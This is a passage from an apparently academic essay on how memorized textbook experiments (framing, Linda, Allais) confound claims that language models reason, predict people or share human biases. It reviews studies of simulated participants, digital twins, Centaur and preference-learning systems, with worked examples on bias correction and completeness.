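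Asking the models to imagine being human helped only a little. Across the four changes, the number of human-like responses at temperature zero rose from 13 to 27 out of 112, while 73 responses stayed in the same non-human category. Instruction tuning had a similarly limited effect in three pairs of Qwen3 models. It lowered 25 of 48 bids but moved only 10 of 42 responses closer to the human pattern. Tuning can therefore make a model's bids look more cautious without making it respond to new rules as people do. But Huang and colleagues did not give the same prompts to people, so the human pattern is an expectation rather than a measured result.

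## What contamination means for simulated people and learned preferences

Many models offered a modest sum for the original coin game, much as people do, but their offers no longer resembled people's when the rules changed. How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim about the model.

If a model shows the usual framing effect on the Asian disease problem, a researcher might conclude that the model reasons badly, that it can predict how people choose, or that it has itself acquired a human inconsistency. Contamination affects each of these conclusions differently.

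Contamination most directly undermines claims about reasoning, since a memorized solution to the Linda problem is no evidence that a model can apply the conjunction rule. Failures are just as hard to interpret, because a model that repeats typical human answers to the disease problem might still be able to work out that the two wordings are equivalent.

When the goal is prediction, it is legitimate for a model to use knowledge of past experiments. A psychologist who has read two hundred framing studies should forecast the next one better than someone who has read none. The forecasts only have to be accurate on new cases. A model that predicted the famous 50-point effect for every framing problem would do badly, since people's average effect on similar problems is less than half as large.

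The claim that a model has taken on human inconsistencies is about its own choices, both in experiments and outside them. A paradigm script can produce the famous pattern even if the model has no general tendency to be inconsistent. In Bose's study, gpt-oss-120B showed a large framing effect when the prompt named the experiment, but almost none when it didn't. Someone who saw only the first result might expect the model to give inconsistent advice about a real outbreak.

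A model answering "Which program would you choose?" gives its own choice, while a model answering "What share of people would choose Program A?" predicts other people's choices. A person or a model can make that prediction well without showing the framing effect in their own choices. When a prompt tells the model to answer as a 45-year-old nurse, the model has to predict the nurse's choice and present it as its own, so an inconsistent answer might only mean that the model predicts nurses will be inconsistent.

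### When a match with people carries over

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers justify using models as stand-ins for people. Researchers often show that a model matches human results in some experiments, then rely on it in related experiments that have no human data. If the model matches because the first experiments were in its training data, there is less reason to expect a match in the others.

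Few researchers check for this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review by Anthis and colleagues, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which covered 53 studies comparing models with people. Only one compared a model's predictions on novel scenarios with human predictions of the same data. That count may slightly understate how many researchers check, because it excludes studies that tested new scenarios without asking people to forecast the results.

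A high replication rate on published experiments can also mislead. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Cui and colleagues, who ran models on 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. This could happen if a model follows a paradigm script and shows an effect whenever the materials suggest one. It could also happen because models' answers often vary less than people's, which makes even a small difference statistically significant.

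Hullman and colleagues then ask when a researcher could simply replace people with a model. They give two conditions, using a framework by Ludwig and colleagues. The first is that the training data contains none of the scenarios the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Otherwise, the model's error on the tested scenarios may understate its error on the rest. For a commercial model with secret training data, researchers can meet this condition only by using scenarios they know are newer than the data.

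A researcher who only wants to measure accuracy can avoid this condition by defining a finite set of problems, such as everything a particular generator can produce, and collecting human answers to a random sample. The model may have memorized some of the problems, but those will make up about the same share of the sample as of the whole set, so the estimate is still sound. The estimate applies only to that set, so accuracy on generated Allais pairs would not indicate accuracy on framing problems.

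The second condition is that the model's errors don't distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Suppose 63 percent of people take the sure option under the gain wording of a new problem and 41 percent under the loss wording, while a model predicts 68 and 36 percent. Each prediction is only 5 points off, and the two errors average zero. The error in the framing effect is nevertheless

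$$(68 - 36) - (63 - 41) = 32 - 22 = 10 \text{ points},$$

which makes the predicted effect almost half again as large as the real one. A model that has learned what framing experiments are supposed to show could easily make this kind of error.

For studies meant to confirm a hypothesis, Hullman and colleagues favor combining the model's answers with some human ones. In the simplest version, the researcher measures the model's bias on problems that people have also answered, then subtracts it. For example, a model might show an average framing effect of 32 points across 200 new stories. If the effect on 40 of those stories is 30 points for the model and 20 for people, the bias is 10 points, and the corrected estimate for all 200 is 32 − 10 = 22 points. This works if the 40 stories are a random sample of the 200. The correction could be badly wrong if the researcher measured the bias on the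 Asian disease problem instead, because the model may have memorized that problem and not the others.

### Predicting experiments before they are published

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, is the only study that passed the review's test. It began as a working paper in 2024. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments run on nationally representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They gave GPT-4 the materials of each experiment and profiles of fictional participants, had it simulate those participants' responses, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

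The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the experiments' results was 0.85, which matched or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters. It was 0.90 for experiments whose results had not been published, and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 should have done worse on those experiments if its success depended on remembering published results, so this is the strongest evidence that recall does not explain all success.

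The result doesn't show that GPT-4 worked out the responses from scratch. The experiments were registered in advance, and a registered plan can reveal the expected result if it is online. GPT-4 could also have used general knowledge of how Americans respond to certain arguments, or of what similar experiments usually find. The result can still support a claim that GPT-4 predicts people's responses, but we can't tell from it whether GPT-4 reasons well or shares people's inconsistencies.

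A high correlation also doesn't show that a model predicts the size of effects correctly. If three treatments shift people's answers by 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a German newspaper report on the version that *Nature* published in July 2026, GPT-4 overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, and human forecasters tended to overestimate them too. GPT-4's predictions were much less accurate for 15 large studies with field experiments. Anthis and colleagues add that the correlations were low for differences in effects between demographic groups. GPT-4 could therefore help a researcher choose which of ten messages to test, but not estimate how much the best one would change people's minds or whether it would work better on women than on men.

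Newer models can still get the size of an effect wrong. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave three models the materials from an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without a credibility label from an AI system. Among the human participants, the labels explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The figure was 0.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 percent for a Gemma model, but 16.8 percent for a small Llama model. Llama's predicted shifts in ratings across headlines and political groups still had a correlation of 0.72 with the human shifts.

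Another way to rule out recall is to make predictions before the human data exists. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026) describes a study that did so with newly written questionnaires, one of which was based on a Bosch oven manual. GPT-4 predicted the pattern of average answers well, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.85, though this success was again in predicting a group rather than its individual members.

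### Matching a group without predicting its members

A digital twin is a model given one person's data to answer as that person would. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models as twins of the 2,058 Americans in the Twin-2K-500 dataset, which includes versions of all three famous problems. Each prompt contained a profile built from one person's survey responses, followed by the new questions.

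Averaged over 17 tasks, the twins' accuracy was between 68 and 72 percent. On the famous problems, however, their answers had almost no relationship to those of the people they represented:

| Problem | Lowest correlation among the models | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | −0.028 | 0.029 |
| Allais | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Framing | −0.034 | 0.041 |

Some correlations are missing because every twin gave the same answer, which leaves nothing to correlate.

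Accuracy can be high even when the correlation is near zero. The table illustrates this with three invented sets of twins for 100 people, 60 of whom take a gamble and 40 the sure option.

| What the twins do | Share of twins gambling | Twins matching their own person | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 twins, picked at random, gamble | 60% | 52% on average | 0 on average |
| All 100 gamble | 100% | 60% | Undefined |
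| Only 2 gamble, and both match their person | 2% | 42% | 0.12 |

The first set reproduces the group result exactly, and the second gets more individuals right by ignoring the differences between them, but neither distinguishes gamblers from cautious people. A researcher who reported only the group share would prefer the first set, and one who reported only accuracy would prefer the second.

The third set shows how low variation limits a correlation. No cautious person's twin gambles, but only two twins gamble at all, so the correlation can't rise above 0.12. Zhang and Ma found that twins' answers varied much less than people's and moved toward the average. On a rating scale, lower variation need not reduce the correlation if the twins keep people in the right order. But if nearly all the twins answer 3 or 4 on a six-point scale, their answers no longer show most of the differences between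 people.

People's own inconsistency also limits how accurate any twin can be. Earlier twins built by the dataset's creators were about 72 percent accurate. According to Hullman and colleagues, that was 88 percent of the accuracy with which people's first answers predicted their later ones, which implies that people repeated their own answers only about 81 or 82 percent of the time. If a person picks the safe Allais gamble in one wave and the risky one in the next, a twin's answer can't match both. We therefore can't blame the models for all of the near-zero correlations without knowing how consistently people answered those particular questions.

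The twins did better when Zhang and Ma compared a person's whole pattern of answers with the twin's, and the correlations were medium to large. But a twin can score that well even if its answers reflect little about that particular person. If nearly everyone rates one item high and another low, a twin that gives the average answer to each will match most people's pattern.

The models also did not consistently reproduce the group results. They reproduced between 5 (a Gemma model) and 11 (DeepSeek V4-Flash) of the 16 effects in the human data, and none of the three DeepSeek models showed the framing effect. Memory can remove a bias even when what the model remembers is unrelated to any experiment. When Qwen 2.5 Max was shown an irrelevant number and then asked how many African countries there are, it gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95 percent of cases, so the irrelevant number could hardly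 influence its answers.

Zhang and Ma say that the conjunction fallacy was more likely to persist than other biases. Recalling the textbook answer would have the opposite effect, and Bini and colleagues found perfect scores on the Linda problem. The difference between the two results could arise because the twins answered another version of the question or because they were playing a particular person. Zhang and Ma suggest that Linda's description still leads a model to treat the feminist detail as natural, and they propose comparing the vignette with a mathematically equivalent problem without the story.

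The low correlations don't show whether the models had memorized the three problems. A model that gives every twin the same memorized answer will produce no differences between people, but so will a model that solves the problem correctly each time. The low correlations do make it unlikely that the models used memorized answers from the actual participants. The dataset is public, so a model could have trained on those answers, but if it had memorized them and used them here, the correlations should have been far above zero.

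### Centaur's unseen experiments

Models can be fine-tuned as well as prompted to imitate people. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model called Centaur, published in *Nature* in 2025, on human choices from psychology experiments. They claim that it can predict behavior in "any experiment expressible in natural language". They tested it on participants and experiments left out of the fine-tuning data. Some of these experiments had a new cover story, a changed structure or an unfamiliar kind of task.

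Predicting new participants in a familiar experiment is a different test from predicting behavior in a new experiment. A model trained on 900 participants in a gambling task can predict the other 100 well by learning how people usually behave in that task. Giving the task a new cover story tests whether the model's success depends on the original wording. Changing the task's structure, such as by offering three options instead of two, is an even harder test because the model can't simply reuse the choices it has learned.

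However, an experiment that is absent from the fine-tuning data may still be in the pretraining data. Binz and colleagues' LogProber check couldn't rule out that the base model had read a description of the results. The same doubt applies to a similar project by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* describes models fine-tuned on experiments from a collection of 210, with 2.9 million responses. It reports that the best model's predictions for unseen studies matched the distribution of human responses 36 percent better than the same model's predictions before fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining can't explain this improvement alone, because both versions of the model had the same pretraining. It could still contribute if fine-tuning taught the model to make better use of what it had read.

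*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) refers to pointed methodological critiques of Centaur's broad claim and an active debate over what exactly such models predict. One concern is whether Centaur follows the task it is given. In many experiments, a person makes dozens of similar choices, and the model receives the earlier ones when it predicts the next. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without using the instructions.

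Binz and colleagues partly addressed this by letting Centaur generate whole sequences of choices from its own earlier responses. A more direct check would be to change only the goal. If the instructions tell participants to lose as many points as possible, people will start to avoid the button that gives the most points. A model that follows the task should predict that change from the first few choices, while one that relies on patterns learned from ordinary gambling tasks should keep predicting the button that gives the most points.

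### Testing a system that learns preferences

Some systems infer what people want from their choices in order to recommend an option or act for them. The same problem arises with these systems as with simulated participants. If developers test such a system on the Allais problem and its output indicates that people like certainty, it may have learned this from the choices it observed or from a textbook.

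The first requirement for a test is therefore new choices. Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that a flexible model can look accurate because it has memorized peculiarities of its training data, so researchers set some data aside for testing. With a language model, setting aside part of the researcher's own dataset isn't enough, because the pretraining data may already include that part.

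The second requirement is human data on the same choices. Without it, a low score on new problems could mean that the system failed or that people's answers were unpredictable. Liang describes a measure called completeness, which separates the two:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive guess} - \text{error of the model}}{\text{error of a naive guess} - \text{lowest achievable error}}.$$

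Peterson and colleagues' results for random gambles provide an example. A coin toss would mispredict the majority's choice half the time. Prospect theory was wrong in 17.7 percent of problems, and the neural network in 15.2 percent. If we treat the network's error as the lowest achievable, the completeness of prospect theory is (50 − 17.7)/(50 − 15.2), or 93 percent. A researcher could calculate completeness separately for famous and new problems. If a preference-learning system scored 95 percent on the famous problems and 60 percent on the new ones, the drop would probably not be because the new problems were harder to predict.

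Liang notes that if people value the same lottery differently when its presentation changes, no model given only the prizes and probabilities can predict their answers perfectly. Suppose again that 63 percent choose the sure option under the gain wording and 41 percent under the loss wording. Such a model has to give the same prediction for both, and its best prediction, 52 percent, is off by 11 points each time.

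If the system is also given the wording, it can predict both figures correctly, but those predictions don't show which program to recommend. A system that treats each choice as a statement of what the person wants would recommend the sure program to someone who reads about survivors and the gamble to someone who reads about deaths. The third requirement is therefore to record what people would endorse separately from what they chose. Tversky and Kahneman made this distinction in their 1981 paper, where they wrote that people would normally want their preferences not to depend on the wording, but often don't know how to resolve the inconsistency once they notice it.

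Expected utility theory can't be used to fill in the missing answer for the Allais problem, because people disagree about whether to follow it. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, at first chose as most people do. After he laid out the gambles by ticket, he changed his second choice and concluded that he had corrected an error. Allais didn't consider the usual pattern an error. A system that always converted that pattern into choices consistent with the theory would represent Savage's preferences correctly but not Allais's.

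A researcher using the delivery contracts could first record people's choices, then show them the table of cases with a short argument for consistency and another for valuing certainty. The researcher should vary the order of the arguments, since people may favor whichever they read last. Participants could then revise either choice or keep both. The system would have to predict both the original and final choices, for contracts that appear nowhere in print.

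Researchers need human data on reconsidered answers as much as on first choices, because Savage's argument is very probably in a language model's training data too. When asked what people would endorse on reflection, the model may give the textbook answer even if most of the participants keep their first choices, K and W, after looking at the table.
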